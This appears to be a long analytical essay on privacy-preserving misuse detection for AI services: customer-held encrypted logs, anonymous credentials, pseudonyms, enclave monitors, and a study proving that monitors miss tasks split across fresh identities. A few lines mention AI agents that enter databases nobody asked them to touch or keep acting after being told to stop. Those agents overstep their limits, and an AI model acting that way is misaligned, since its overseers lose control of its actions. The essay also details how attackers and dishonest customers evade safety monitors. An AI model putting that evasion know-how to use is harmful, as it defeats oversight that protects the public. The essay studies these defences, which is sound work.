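Encryption protects stored conversations only until they are decrypted. The provider's software has to decrypt them to compare them, so the customer must let it use the key. The text is then readable in a computer's memory, and whether the provider's staff can see it depends on who controls that computer and what software it runs.

A company can promise to keep its employees out of customer data and enforce that promise with ordinary access controls, but customers still have to trust the company. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues for guarantees that customers can audit. Tetali suggests combining encryption with enclaves and remote attestation, in which a machine proves to an outsider which software it is running.

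Attestation can prove that the software hasn't changed since someone approved it, but not that it should have been approved. Tetali lists software updates among the open problems, and they are particularly difficult here because a monitor needs frequent changes as people find new ways around it. Any new version could also read more or send out more than the last, so customers would want to inspect each one closely. But a customer who knew exactly what the monitor looked for could avoid it.

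Gogia thinks the approach is entirely feasible and the hard part is verification. CBINEWS also reports Gogia's more basic point that no system can detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information from earlier. Under these schemes, "zero retention" therefore means that the provider retains nothing while the customer keeps a full record.

### Whether a customer will report itself

The customer often has good reason to cooperate. If a thief is using a bank's stolen login details, the bank is the victim and wants to know quickly. The same is true if an AI agent breaks into an internal database that nobody asked it to touch or, in an example from OpenAI, keeps acting after someone tells it to stop. Most companies would also want to know if an employee was using their account to plan burglaries.

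But sometimes the misuse is good for the customer's business. A company that sells an assistant built on Claude might receive an alert about one of its best-paying clients. Sometimes the customer is the attacker. If the platform that hid life scientists' requests from Anthropic behind a zero-retention service had used EFS, the alerts would have gone to the people doing the hiding. They would have learned that the software had detected them and which activity had triggered the alerts.

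Anthropic can reduce this risk by choosing its customers carefully, and it offers EFS only to eligible organisations. That will become harder if it extends EFS to third-party services with customers of their own, which it says it is working on. Anthropic would then rely on each service to know its users and act on alerts about them.

OpenAI's design copes better with a dishonest customer, who can't stop an alert's category and severity from reaching OpenAI. But OpenAI then has very little evidence for deciding how to respond. If the alert is "cyberattack planning, high severity", OpenAI can't check whether the customer is planning an attack or testing its own defences. The customer can show which by sharing the conversation, but a law firm, for example, may have no right to share it.

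OpenAI also can't treat a refusal to share as an admission of guilt. Suppose that one alert in twenty is correct, that guilty customers never share their records, and that 60% of innocent customers do. Then about 12% of the flagged customers who refuse are guilty, compared with 5% of all flagged customers. If OpenAI cut off everyone who refused, about seven out of eight of them would be innocent.

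Customers who hold the record can also change it. An attacker who controls the storage could delete the second of three requests before the software reads it. Anthropic already rejects requests to Fable 5 from organisations that haven't set up the required retention, but this only shows that the storage is switched on, not that its contents are complete.

A provider could detect missing records without keeping any text. One standard method is a hash chain. A hash function *H* turns any data into a short fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find different data with the same fingerprint. The provider starts with a fixed value *h*₀, and computes a new fingerprint from the previous one each time it sends an encrypted record *r*ᵢ to the customer:

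*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ)

The provider keeps only the latest fingerprint, which is typically 32 bytes. When the monitoring software reads the customer's storage, it recalculates the fingerprint, which won't match if the customer has deleted, altered or reordered any record. To let old records expire, the provider could also keep one fingerprint for each day and start the calculation from the oldest day still in the window.

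Neither company's announcement describes a check like this, but it would fit their promises fairly well, because the fingerprint of an encrypted record reveals practically nothing about the text. Anthropic already keeps fingerprints of prompts for a short time under zero retention for one optional feature. The check would show that records are missing but not why, so the provider would still have to decide whether to believe a customer who blamed a storage fault.

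### Misuse spread over several customers

OpenAI lists coordination across accounts among the risks it wants to detect, and Anthropic writes that detection requires comparing data "across time and accounts". One large customer may have thousands of accounts, so software that reads only that customer's storage could fit both descriptions. Neither company says in its announcement whether the software can compare conversations from different customers.

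A burglar with access to accounts at the electricity company, a courier firm and a staffing agency could leave one harmless request in each firm's storage, as when several translators serve one solver. OpenAI's signals wouldn't help, because the software sends a signal only after it finds something suspicious.

The provider's software has permission to read all three firms' records, so it could in principle compare them. The monitor that Brown and colleagues built makes such comparisons by having a judge read a new request alongside similar ones from other accounts. Doing the same here would put the courier firm's text next to the electricity company's, although both were told that their records would stay with them. An alert would also be hard to word, because the provider could not explain to the courier firm why an ordinary route request was suspicious without revealing something about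 the other two firms.

The provider could instead take away a numerical summary of each conversation and compare the summaries on its own machines. It would then be keeping a record derived from customers' conversations, and many customers would probably consider that a form of retention. Customers who reach Claude through different cloud companies add another obstacle, because each cloud company runs its own monitoring. (The 30-day rule had this weakness too.)

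This matters more if attackers can easily get inside several approved customers. An espionage group that opens its own accounts will usually have ordinary ones, whose logs the provider still keeps and can compare. But Anthropic has seen people steal businesses' login details, and it has found North Korean workers using Claude to hold remote jobs under false identities. Someone with jobs at three companies would have legitimate access to three separate stores of records, and none of the employers would have reason to suspect a connection.

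### Personal accounts

Neither scheme covers people who use a chatbot through a personal account. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans are outside the system, and that zero retention never applied to them. Anthropic also keeps conversations from its consumer plans.

This helps with detection, since providers can still link requests from the accounts that are easiest for a stranger to open. It is much less satisfactory for privacy, because someone asking about an illness on a personal account has to accept the provider's standard terms and can't negotiate about who reads their conversations, as a bank can.

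### What a translator and solver could borrow

In both systems, one party keeps the record and another searches it, and a translator and solver pair could work the same way. A bank would store what its staff typed to the translator, and the provider's software would scan the stored text. The solver would still receive only formal problems.

Customer storage could also make the translator's ledger easier to check. The translator could keep dated labels for deciding whether to refuse a request, while the customer kept the original text. An inspector or a separate program could then compare a sample of labels with that text without the provider keeping a copy. The ledger would still be necessary because the monitoring in EFS scans traffic after it is stored and produces alerts for people to investigate, so the burglar would have all three answers by the time the electricity company's staff opened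 the Safety Case.

OpenAI's narrow signal is worth copying too. With 20 categories and 5 levels of severity, an alert could take 100 forms and carry at most 6.6 bits of information, apart from what its timing revealed. The provider could use it to suspend an account without learning what anyone had asked. The solver doesn't need to receive the alert at all.

Both systems protect customers from the provider's staff, but neither company tried to achieve solver ignorance. The solver, the model that answers a request, still reads every name, date and personal detail in it, just as it would under ordinary retention. The monitoring software then reads the conversations again as a history. To achieve solver ignorance, the provider therefore could not use the solver as the monitor and would have to keep the monitor's findings out of the solver's training data.

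The companies' promises not to train on business data would help with that last requirement. Pogorelec reports that under EFS, Anthropic's promise covers its classifiers as well as its models. But a solver would need a stricter rule, because a customer can waive a promise made for the customer's benefit.

Some of the practical drawbacks would also carry over. Under EFS, Anthropic's service for running large batches of requests accepts no new work, and its hosted agents don't run. A customer that uses its own encryption key with the strongest models also loses structured outputs, a feature that makes the model answer in a fixed format. A translator has to produce formal problems in a fixed format, so its designers would need another way to enforce that format.

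These schemes give users less privacy than the phrase "zero data retention" suggests. If an employee asks the company assistant about an illness, and neither the provider nor the employer keeps a log, the question disappears after the assistant answers it. Under EFS, the question is stored, and the employer controls the storage, holds the keys and decides who may read it.

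## Linking requests without identifying the person

The arrangements described so far keep a person's requests under a name, an account or an employer. But a program could catch the burglar without a name, as long as it can link the requests for gaps, a route and a schedule. Supporters of a more technical approach think cryptography and sealed hardware can link requests without revealing who sent them.

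Most of the tools were built for other purposes. *STAR* (2026), a design that uses enclaves to help limit anonymous users' requests, gives the example of an AI service for personal health questions. The provider has to cap how much each user asks because answers cost money, but it shouldn't need to trace anyone's questions to do so.

### Tokens that the issuer signs without seeing them

Privacy Pass is an internet standard that lets people make requests using anonymous single-use tokens. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explains how it works. The central tool is a blind signature, which is like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. The signature transfers to the sheet inside, but the signer never sees what is written on it.

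1. The user's device picks a long random number, called a nullifier.
2. It disguises the nullifier using a second random number and sends the result to the issuer, which knows the user and checks that they haven't had too many tokens.
3. The issuer signs the disguised number and sends it back.
4. The device removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original nullifier.
5. Later, the device sends the nullifier and signature with a request, and no name. The provider checks the signature, checks that nobody has used that nullifier before, and answers.

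A toy version with small numbers shows why the disguise comes off cleanly. All the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 33. The issuer signs a number by raising it to a secret power, 7, and anyone can check a signature by raising it to a public power, 3. Suppose the nullifier is 5 and the disguising number is 2. The device sends 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves 7. The issuer computes 7⁷, which leaves 28. The device divides by 2 and gets 14, and the signature is valid because 14³ = 2,744 leaves 5. The issuer has seen only 7 and 28, while the provider later sees 5 and 14. Since a different disguise would have turned a different nullifier into the same 7, the issuer's notes don't help anyone match the two pairs. (Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.)

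The provider therefore learns that a request comes from someone within their quota, but learns nothing that connects it to any other request. This holds even if the issuer and the provider are the same company, as long as many people use tokens and something hides their network addresses. Apple uses relays to hide these addresses. The essay *private ai clouds are the future of inference* points out that the relay operators could identify a user's request if they colluded with Apple.

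The text of a request can also reveal who wrote it. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested this on real conversations. Their program compared anonymous conversations with older ones whose authors the provider already knew and picked the closest match in meaning. It correctly linked at least one conversation to its author for 50–75% of about 30 programmers and for up to 10% of users of a general chatbot. At those settings, it also wrongly matched up to 10% of people who had no earlier conversations. Software that removed names and evened out writing style made almost no difference.

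A translator on the user's device would remove many of these clues, because the provider would receive only formal problems. This would protect privacy well, but the translator is also supposed to refuse harmful requests. The burglar could replace the translator on their device with one that never refuses, and the provider would then see only a table of distances and a valid token.

### What a quota can catch

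A provider has to sign every simple token individually and can't cancel tokens after issuing them. Cloudflare describes two proposed successors. One of them, the Anonymous Rate-Limited Credential (ARC), lets a user derive many single-use tokens from one credential. In Cloudflare's tests, a server took about 1.35 milliseconds to issue a credential good for 1,000 requests, compared with 99 milliseconds for 1,000 separate tokens of an older type. The provider still can't cancel an ARC credential after issuing it.

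An Anonymous Credit Token (ACT) contains a balance. With each request, the user shows that the balance is large enough by using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The server then issues a replacement token with a lower balance, without learning what the balance is. It can subtract more for a suspicious request, or refuse to issue a replacement.

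A credit balance that isn't tied to a name can stop some attacks. Suppose each user has 1,000 credits, an ordinary request uses 1 and a blocked one uses 100. Someone who keeps sending variations of a forbidden request runs out after ten blocked attempts, just as if the provider had counted the attempts under their name. This should appeal to providers that want records mainly to stop repeated attempts.

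The burglar would spend three credits on three requests. A courier, a utility and a rota planner would spend one credit each to make one of the same requests, so the provider has no reason to charge the burglar more. A quota could stop the burglar only if it allowed at most two requests, which would make the service useless to everyone else. Cloudflare acknowledges that attack patterns may emerge only across many requests, and calls ACT's changing balance a rudimentary defence.

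### A ticket that exposes anyone who uses it twice

Anonymous credentials are easy to copy. The illustrated primer *Anonymous credentials* warns that a thief could clone a stolen credential many times without anyone noticing, because nobody can trace its uses. One solution is to make overuse reveal the user's secret key.

Crapis and Buterin, in *ZK API Usage Credits*, proposed this in 2026 for paid access to language models. A user might deposit $100 worth of digital currency and then send 500 anonymous requests. The user has a secret key *k* and a series of numbered tickets. Each ticket defines a straight line,

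*y* = *k* + *a* · *x*

where the slope *a* is different for every ticket and *x* is a fingerprint of the request. The device reveals *x* and *y* with each request, along with a proof that it calculated them correctly and that the deposit covers the cost. It also sends a nullifier derived from *a*, so the provider can tell if someone uses the same ticket again.

Suppose *k* is 7 and the first ticket has a slope of 3. If the request's fingerprint is 2, the device sends the point (2, 13). Countless lines pass through that point, so the provider can't work out the key from it. If the user uses the same ticket for another request with fingerprint 5, the device has to send (5, 22). The provider now has two points on the same line, so it can calculate the slope, 3, and the value at *x* = 0, which is the key, 7.

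The penalty is severe because anyone who has the key can take the deposit. The provider could also use the key to recalculate the nullifiers of all the user's earlier tickets and link all their past requests. Crapis and Buterin add a separate deposit for violations of the provider's rules, such as asking how to build a weapon. The provider can destroy that deposit but can't keep it, so it doesn't profit from false accusations.

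One commenter on the *ZK API Usage Credits* proposal noted that the deposit is a public transaction, so it may identify someone as a user of the service before they send any requests. Another commenter, who had worked on systems that run models, warned that the length and timing of answers could let a provider group requests by user even if the cryptography worked perfectly. This commenter suggested charging flat prices for a few standard sizes of request and answer, at an extra cost of perhaps 20 to 40%.

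A supporter of the scheme described its main benefit with an example. If someone asks about a local restaurant in one conversation and how to overthrow the Iranian government in another, the provider can't tell that the same person asked both. This protection is valuable to a dissident, but it also helps the burglar, who can spend a different ticket on each of three harmless requests. The burglar breaks no rule, and the provider can't connect the requests.

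### Pseudonyms for one service and one month

A provider can link a user's requests for a limited time by asking for a temporary pseudonym. The user's device holds a secret that an authority has certified. To make the pseudonym, the device puts the secret, the name of the service and the current month through a one-way function, which is practically impossible to reverse. The pseudonym is the same for every request to that service that month, but looks unrelated to the user's pseudonyms in other months or at other services. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the pseudonym comes from a certified secret without revealing which one.

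*ZebraLancer* (2018), a system for anonymous crowd work, uses a method like this, called common-prefix-linkable authentication. Anyone can link two messages from a user if both begin with the same agreed text, such as the name of a task. If the beginnings differ, even the authority that registered the user can't link them. *Clear Human Web* (2026) cites a European Commission discussion paper about using pseudonyms in the European Union's digital identity wallets.

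The provider sees a month of someone's requests under a pseudonym, with no name attached, so it can run the same checks as on an ordinary account. It could refuse the burglar's third request and reject that pseudonym for the rest of the month. The text of the requests could still reveal who the person is, and more easily than with tokens, because the provider can read a month of requests together.

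Pseudonyms that change on a fixed schedule can split up related requests. Suppose the burglar sends requests on days 1, 11 and 21. A rolling 30-day ledger always links all three, but 30-day pseudonyms link them only if the pseudonym doesn't change between the first and last. If the burglar doesn't plan around the change, the chance of linking all three is one in three. With 60-day pseudonyms, it rises to two in three.

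Overlapping periods don't solve this. If each request carried one pseudonym that changed on the 1st and another that changed on the 15th, the provider could use the one that hadn't changed to link the old and new versions of the other. It could follow a regular user for years. The provider has to either leave a gap that attackers can use or keep the ability to link a user's requests indefinitely.

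### Opening the record after three flags

Threshold disclosure keeps a person's identity, or the content of their requests, unreadable until the provider has flagged a certain number of those requests. It relies on secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979.

Crapis and Buterin's proposal uses a simple case, a straight line. Two points determine a line, so using a ticket twice reveals the key. To require three flags to reveal the key, the device can use a parabola instead, because any two points lie on many different parabolas.

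Suppose the key that unlocks the user's record is 5, and the device hides it in the curve

*y* = 5 + 2*x* + *x*²

The key is the height of the curve at *x* = 0. Each flagged request gives the provider one more point.

| Flagged requests | Points the provider has | Keys that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 8) | Any number |
| 2 | (1, 8) and (2, 13) | Any number |
| 3 | (1, 8), (2, 13) and (3, 20) | Only 5 |

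If the provider has only the first two points, the key could be 0, which would make the third point (3, 15), or 9, which would make it (3, 24). Every possible key matches some third point, so the provider can't rule any out. With all three points, it can calculate the key as 3 × 8 − 3 × 13 + 20 = 5.

Apple designed a system of this type in 2021 to find known child sexual abuse images among photos people uploaded to iCloud. The user's device would compare a fingerprint of each photo with a disguised list of fingerprints of known images, and attach an encrypted voucher to the upload. Each match would give Apple one share of a key. After about 30 matches, Apple would have enough shares to open the vouchers for the matching photos, and an employee would check them before reporting anyone. Below that number, Apple could not open any of the vouchers. Critics feared that governments would demand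 that Apple add other images to the list, and Apple abandoned the plan in 2022.

The threshold suited that problem because a single real match was already incriminating. Apple required 30 only to protect users from matching errors. None of the burglar's requests is incriminating on its own, so a detector that checks them one at a time contributes no points, and the key stays hidden however low the threshold is.

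Making the detector more sensitive doesn't help either. If it flagged every request about gaps, routes or schedules, couriers would lose their anonymity within a morning. Even if it wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless requests, an honest user who sends 300 a month would have a 58% chance of losing their anonymity within a month at a threshold of three flags. A threshold of 30 would make this practically impossible, but it would also miss the burglar, who sends only three requests.

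### A ledger that the user carries

Cryptography can do more with combinations of requests than count flags. *zk-promises* (Shih, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes anonymous accounts whose records are stored on the users' own devices. Its main example is an anonymous Wikipedia editor. A moderator may decide that an edit was abusive long after the editor has left, and the editor has good reason to avoid receiving that decision.

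Each time an editor makes a change, their device sends a ticket that a moderator can later use to post an encrypted instruction on a public board, such as "lower this person's reputation" or "ban them", without finding out who they are. Before the next edit, the editor has to prove that their device has checked the board recently, for example within 24 hours, and has carried out every instruction meant for it. The proof also shows that the editor's reputation is still high enough. The server can check the proof in less than 4 milliseconds. No third party can identify the editor.

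Shih and colleagues built this for moderation, but the records can follow any rule someone can write as a program, so they could hold the translator's ledger. The translator would label the burglar's first request "find when buildings are empty", and the burglar's device would have to add that label to its private record before receiving the answer. The device would have to record a label for the route request in the same way. To get the schedule, it would have to prove that the new label didn't complete a harmful task, and no valid proof would exist. The provider would refuse the request but couldn't tell which earlier requests had led to the refusal.

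This design comes closest, among the purely cryptographic ones, to catching the burglar without giving the provider a linked record. Like the translator's own ledger, it blocks the utility with repair crews and misses any unlisted combination. Two people with a credential each can still pool their answers because, as Sun and colleagues stress, they do so outside the service.

### A monitor inside sealed hardware

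Noticing a combination that nobody has listed requires reading the requests together. An enclave, one of the tools Tetali recommends, lets a program do that without showing the text to the people who run the computer.

An enclave is useful only if the user's device can verify what is running in it, which remote attestation makes possible. *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026) describes how this works for a small company's journal software, which sends some of its work to a rented machine. Before sending any content or login details, the software on the user's device requests signed evidence from the machine. It checks the chip maker's signature on a report from the processor, a fresh statement of what the machine loaded when it started, and similar evidence from the graphics chip. It compares these with values built into the open-source version the user installed, and sends nothing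 if anything doesn't match.

Attestation can also control access to a decryption key. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes an arrangement in which an enclave gets the key to an encrypted model only after passing attestation. The enclave decrypts the model only inside protected memory, where the machine's administrators can't read it.

A stateful monitor could use both mechanisms. The design below is inferred from these parts and runs the translator and the monitor together in one enclave.

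1. The burglar's device checks the enclave and encrypts the request so that only the enclave can open it.
2. Inside, the translator writes the request as a formal problem.
3. The monitor fetches the same user's earlier requests, which the provider stores in encrypted form, and decrypts them inside the enclave.
4. It reads the old and new requests together. If it finds nothing wrong, the enclave sends the formal problem to the solver.
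5. The enclave encrypts the new request, adds it to the stored record and returns the answer.

| Request | What the monitor can read | Decision | What the provider's staff see | What the solver receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps | The wording and the readings from several buildings | Allow | Encrypted data | A series of numbers and a definition of a gap |
| Route | Both requests, with the same buildings in each | Allow | Encrypted data | A table of distances |
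| Schedule | All three, with jobs planned for when those buildings are empty | Refuse | Encrypted data and an alert without any text | Nothing |

The monitor has much more information than a ledger of labels would provide, because it can detect that all three requests concern the same buildings. It might also find repair orders in a utility's requests and allow those requests. The provider could keep the full text for this purpose, but that would be hard to justify if its staff could read it. The enclave could also compare different customers' requests, as Brown and colleagues' monitor does, without showing one firm's text to another.

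Commercial services are beginning to use this kind of hardware. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on 25 November 2026 that the company was testing Private Inference with a small group of customers. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Private Inference keeps prompts and responses encrypted while a model works on them in what OpenAI calls "attested confidential environments". *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that OpenAI pairs it with Private Safety Processing, although OpenAI didn't mention enclaves when it previewed that system in August.

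### Who learns what

None of these mechanisms requires sending the solver more than the formal problem, because the program that checks a token, pseudonym or proof can discard it first. The solver then gets only the information in that problem, and keeping it ignorant depends on the same precautions as in the earlier designs. The designs differ in what they reveal to everyone else. The table assumes that the provider runs the translator, and that it uses ordinary machines in every row except the last.

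| Mechanism | What becomes linked | What the translator learns | What the provider learns | Who could undo the anonymity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens and quotas | Nothing | One request | One request, from someone within their quota | The provider, from clues in the text or with a relay's help |
| Rate-limiting nullifiers | Nothing, unless someone reuses a ticket | One request | One request, and the key of anyone who reuses a ticket | The provider, after reuse or from clues in the text, timing or deposit |
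| Monthly pseudonyms | One user's requests to one service in one month | A month of requests | A month of requests without a name | The provider, from clues in the text |
| Threshold disclosure of identity | Flagged requests, once there are enough | One request | The text of each request, and the name after enough flags | The provider, after enough flags or from clues in the text |
| Ledger on the user's device | Labels, where only the device can read them | One request | One request, and whether the user passed the check | The provider, from clues in the text |
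| Monitor in an enclave | All the requests that the monitor compares | One request, inside the enclave | Alerts and the timing of requests | Whoever approves the enclave's software, or anyone who breaks the hardware |

The provider can read individual requests in every row except the last. Anonymous credentials therefore protect only part of a user's privacy, because a request about a rare illness in a small town may reveal who sent it even without a name. A provider can combine the approaches, for example by filing the enclave's encrypted records under monthly pseudonyms. Anyone who broke into the enclave would then find conversations without names.

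### The price of a record that nobody can open

The sealed monitor is the strongest of these designs against harm split across requests, but it relies heavily on trust in the software, and attestation is of little use if outsiders can't inspect the attested program. *OpenPcc* (2026) criticises Google's Private AI Compute because its code is closed and Google offers no copy of the finished program to examine. The paper adds that Anthropic's white paper on enclaves gives only a high-level overview.

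Software updates are more dangerous when a monitor keeps a record of past requests. Apple's private cloud deletes each request after answering it, so a new version of the software receives no old conversations. A monitor with a 30-day record has to pass that record to its next version or lose the earlier requests. Whoever approves the new version can therefore approve one that outputs the whole record. The provider could use secret sharing here too, by dividing the approval key among five outside organisations so that at least three must agree to each update. That would protect users better than a promise from the provider, though it would slow down urgent changes.

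Mistakes are also harder to correct. When the monitor wrongly refuses a request, no employee can read the text to find out why. Tetali lists appeals and incidents among the unsolved problems of these systems. A refused user could show the provider their conversation, but would be less likely to do so the more sensitive their questions were.

The engineers who improve the monitor would also have trouble, because they normally learn from attacks that got through, and here they couldn't read the record to find them. They would have to test the live system with simulated burglars and count how many got a schedule, and those tests would cover only tricks the engineers had already thought of.

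## Can a record catch someone who uses many identities?

Every design that links requests needs some sign that they belong together, such as a name, an account, a monthly pseudonym, or the same buildings appearing in three different requests. A burglar who sends three requests from three new accounts may leave none of these signs, and supporters and opponents of keeping a record disagree about whether it could still catch that burglar. Sun and colleagues published the most thorough answer, a proof and a large experiment, in August 2026. Most of their results suggest that a record would struggle to catch such a burglar.

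### Two towns with the same log

A service can link requests from the same account, but it can't tell who ends up with the answers. The proof depends on this limitation.

Imagine two towns, Ashby and Barton, each with an AI service that keeps a complete log. One morning both logs show the same three entries, with the same wording and times.

| Log entry | Who gets the answer in Ashby | Who gets the answer in Barton |
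|---|---|---|
| A new account asks for gaps in some readings | The burglar | A heating engineer |
| Another new account asks for a short route | The burglar | A florist |
| A third new account asks for a schedule | The burglar | A window cleaner |

Someone in Ashby is about to be burgled, and nothing is wrong in Barton. Since the logs are identical, a program that works from the log has to treat the two towns alike. Allowing all three requests gives the burglar a plan, but blocking one also turns away an honest customer in Barton.

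Sun and colleagues prove that this holds however sophisticated the program is. The provider could have a second model read draft answers, inspect the first model's internal activity, or retrain a detector on the log every night, but each method would start from the same entries and so give the same result in both towns. Reviewing past refusals wouldn't help either, because the log doesn't show which were correct.

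Accounts that share a network address or always become active together probably belong to the same person, so the provider can still guess which accounts to link. The proof holds even if the provider uses every clue of this kind. It assumes only that nobody tells the provider who actually combines the answers. In practice, the main concern is how many honest people the provider has to refuse when it guesses.

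### What a perfect detector would have to refuse

Suppose an attacker makes one attempt at each piece of a task, using new identities that look just like those of honest newcomers. Give the provider every other advantage: the whole log, unlimited computing power, and perfect knowledge of which piece each request asks for. Each of the attacker's requests has some harmless twins, the "matched controls" that come from couriers and other honest users. The best the provider can do is then

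success = max(0, 1 − *B*/*D*)

where success is the attacker's chance of getting every piece of a task (the least protected task, if there are several). *B* is the number of harmless twins that the provider blocks on average. *D* is the least number it would have to block to stop every task. To find *D*, take the piece of each task that has the fewest twins, and add up those numbers.

If a piece has ten twins, the attacker's request is one of eleven that look alike, so the provider has to block each twin with the same probability as the request itself. Stopping the request half the time therefore means blocking five twins on average. The provider needs to stop only one piece of each task, and it blocks the fewest twins by choosing the piece that has the fewest. So stopping every task with probability *r* means blocking at least *r* × *D* twins on average, and a provider willing to block *B*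 of them can't push *r* above *B*/*D*.

The complete log and unlimited computing power give the provider almost no advantage over a filter that judges each request by itself, at random. The burglar's task has three pieces. If each has one harmless twin, *D* is 1. To stop half of all burglars, the provider must block half a twin on average, or about 17% of the three, while the filter must block 21%. If either may block only 1% of twins, the burglar succeeds 97% of the time.

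The table applies the formula to the burglar and to the 91 harmful programming tasks that Sun and colleagues assembled, which have 365 pieces in all.

| Case | Harmless twins | *D* | Twins blocked for full protection | Attacker's success if the provider blocks 1% of twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The burglar, one twin per piece | 3 | 1 | 33.3% | 97% |
| 91 tasks, one twin per piece | 365 | 91 | 24.93% | 96% |
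| 91 tasks, 10 to 53 twins per piece | 11,393 | 1,998 | 17.54% | 94% |

The tasks have about four pieces each, so with one twin per piece, full protection requires blocking about a quarter of the twins, or 91. A 1% limit lets the provider block 3.65 twins, about 4% of that number, which leaves the attacker with a 96% chance of success. In the last row, full protection requires blocking a smaller share of the twins because some pieces are less popular than others and the provider can concentrate on those.

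A provider willing to protect only some tasks gets a better tradeoff. It could stop a quarter of the 91 tasks while sacrificing 2.23% of the twins, by choosing the tasks that have an unpopular piece. This policy is sensible if those tasks are also the most dangerous ones, but there is no reason to expect that.

### When honest users come back

The formula assumes that honest requests also arrive under new identities. If they don't, a record becomes far more useful.

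Suppose that all the twins of a piece come from one regular customer with one account. The provider picks a piece from each task and refuses the first request for it from any account it hasn't seen before. This blocks the attacker's new account and refuses each regular customer only once. Across 91 tasks, the provider refuses 91 of 11,393 harmless twins, or about 0.8%, and no attack succeeds. When every account was new, full protection required refusing 17.54% of harmless twins, so recognising regular customers reduces these refusals by a factor of about 22.

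Most services would fall in between. Sun and colleagues randomly sorted the harmless requests into accounts in 800 different ways and tried the same rule on each, blocking at most 1% of twins. The attacker's median success rate was 80%, and in nine cases out of ten the rate was between 36% and 91%. Repeated attempts make the trade-off worse in all of these cases, including the favourable one.

A record of requests is only about as useful as the identities attached to it. This is a problem for anonymous credentials, because with single-use tokens every honest user looks like a newcomer every time. Monthly pseudonyms cause a milder version of the same problem, since regular users look new again at the start of each month.

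### How existing detectors did

Nobody has a perfect detector, though it is useful as a limit. Sun and colleagues also tested eight detectors that a provider could run, adapted from published designs. They let each detector refuse at most 1% of harmless twins and 0.5% of ordinary unrelated requests.

The researchers designed the experiment so that a detector couldn't win by recognising the attacker's phrasing. For each piece, they had a pool of requests whose answers all passed the same automated tests. They ran the experiment 64 times, changing which request's answer went to the attacker but keeping everything the detector could see the same.

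The table shows the attacker's success with one attempt per piece. The researchers set each detector's sensitivity on separate practice tasks, so some detectors went over the limit in the real test. The last two columns cover 11 families of tasks unlike anything the detectors had trained on.

| Detector | Attacker's success, familiar kinds of task | Twins refused | Attacker's success, unfamiliar kinds of task | Twins refused |
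|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word patterns in one request | 94.6% | 1.32% | 100% | 0% |
| Guard model reading one request | 100% | 0% | 99.0% | 0.32% |
| Search for similar earlier requests | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Clusters of similar requests, with a judge | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Running summary of related requests, with a judge | 97.6% | 0.64% | 2.5% | 64.73% |
| Judge that also sees descriptions of harmful tasks | 94.4% | 1.38% | 48.6% | 19.04% |
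| Ledger of neutral descriptions, with a judge | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Ledger of pieces from a known list | 93.9% | 1.42% | 83.5% | 4.56% |

Every detector that stayed within the limits let at least 97% of attacks through. The detector in the running-summary row let only 2.5% through, but it did so by refusing almost two-thirds of the honest people who asked for the same things. On the unfamiliar tasks, even the best settings chosen after seeing the results would have let 96% of attacks through at the 1% limit.

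The detectors were mostly good at recognising the pieces, but they failed because they had no way to tell an attacker's request from a harmless twin. Across 1,381 settings on the unfamiliar tasks, the typical detector blocked attack requests only 1.03 times as often as twins.

Some of the detectors at first scored as high as 0.9999, where 0.5 is chance, but they were picking up a 162-character opening that the researchers' software had added to every harmless twin and to none of the original attack requests. Without that text, the scores fell to between 0.49 and 0.54. Other detectors' excellent results on artificial data may have a similar cause.

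The test put some of these designs at a disadvantage. All four judges used the same small model, with about two billion parameters, because a larger one cost too much to run on so many requests. The detector with clusters imitates the monitor by Brown and colleagues, but its chosen setting blocked nothing, so its result is little evidence of how the original would do with a better judge. The tested versions read only requests, while some of the original systems read answers or monitor what an agent does with its tools. The proof covers a better judge of the same log, but not a detector that can observe what happens to an answer after the user receives it.

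### One ledger for everyone, or one for each account

Sun and colleagues also gave one detector a complete list of tasks and a correct label for every request, then varied whose requests it added together.

| Whose answers share a ledger | Attacker's success | Harmless twins refused |
|---|---|---|
| All users together, with no names | 0% | 22.34% on familiar kinds of task, 25.49% on unfamiliar ones |
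| Each visible identity separately | 100% if the attacker uses fresh identities | 0% |
| Each group of people who really combine their answers | 0% | 0% |

Building the ledger in the last row would require knowing what people do with their answers after they log off. It shows that the labels aren't the problem, since the other two ledgers also have perfect labels.

The ledger for all users appeals to anyone who cares about privacy because it needs no names. It also needs hardly any memory. Once it starts refusing the last piece of a task to everybody, it works as a ban on that piece, and a provider can enforce a ban without a log. The provider would even refuse fewer twins by choosing the banned pieces itself. On the familiar tasks, banning the least popular piece of each would have refused 17.12% of twins, compared with 22.35% for the ledger, which refuses whichever piece happens to come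 last.

The perfect detector doesn't use a record of who asked for what before, either. To reach the limit in the formula, it picks the least popular piece of each task and, with probability *B*/*D*, refuses everyone who asks for it. So if attackers and honest users all arrive as strangers, the best defence keeps no record of anyone, only a count of how often people ask for each piece. That strengthens the case against storing conversations to catch attackers with many identities. If identities are stable, the conclusion reverses, because a record of who has been there before then makes it possible to stop attackers while refusing few honest users.

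### Whether honest twins are common

Both the proof and the experiment measure wrongful refusals as a share of harmless twins. A provider may care more about wrongful refusals as a share of its whole traffic, which can be much smaller. In one of the simulations, only 0.061% of harmless requests asked for any piece on the list. If the ledger for all users refuses a quarter of those, it refuses about 155 harmless requests in every million, which most companies would readily accept. Even the imperfect ledger that matched requests to a known list could stop every attack while refusing about 930 harmless requests in a million.

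Sun and colleagues object to this way of counting because adding unrelated traffic makes the share of users refused look small under any defence, without helping the people it refuses. They're right that it doesn't help those people. A professional security tester who is refused is no better off because the other 999,845 users were asking about recipes. But a provider might reasonably accept those refusals to protect the public from a really dangerous task, and could then look for a way to restore the security testers' access.

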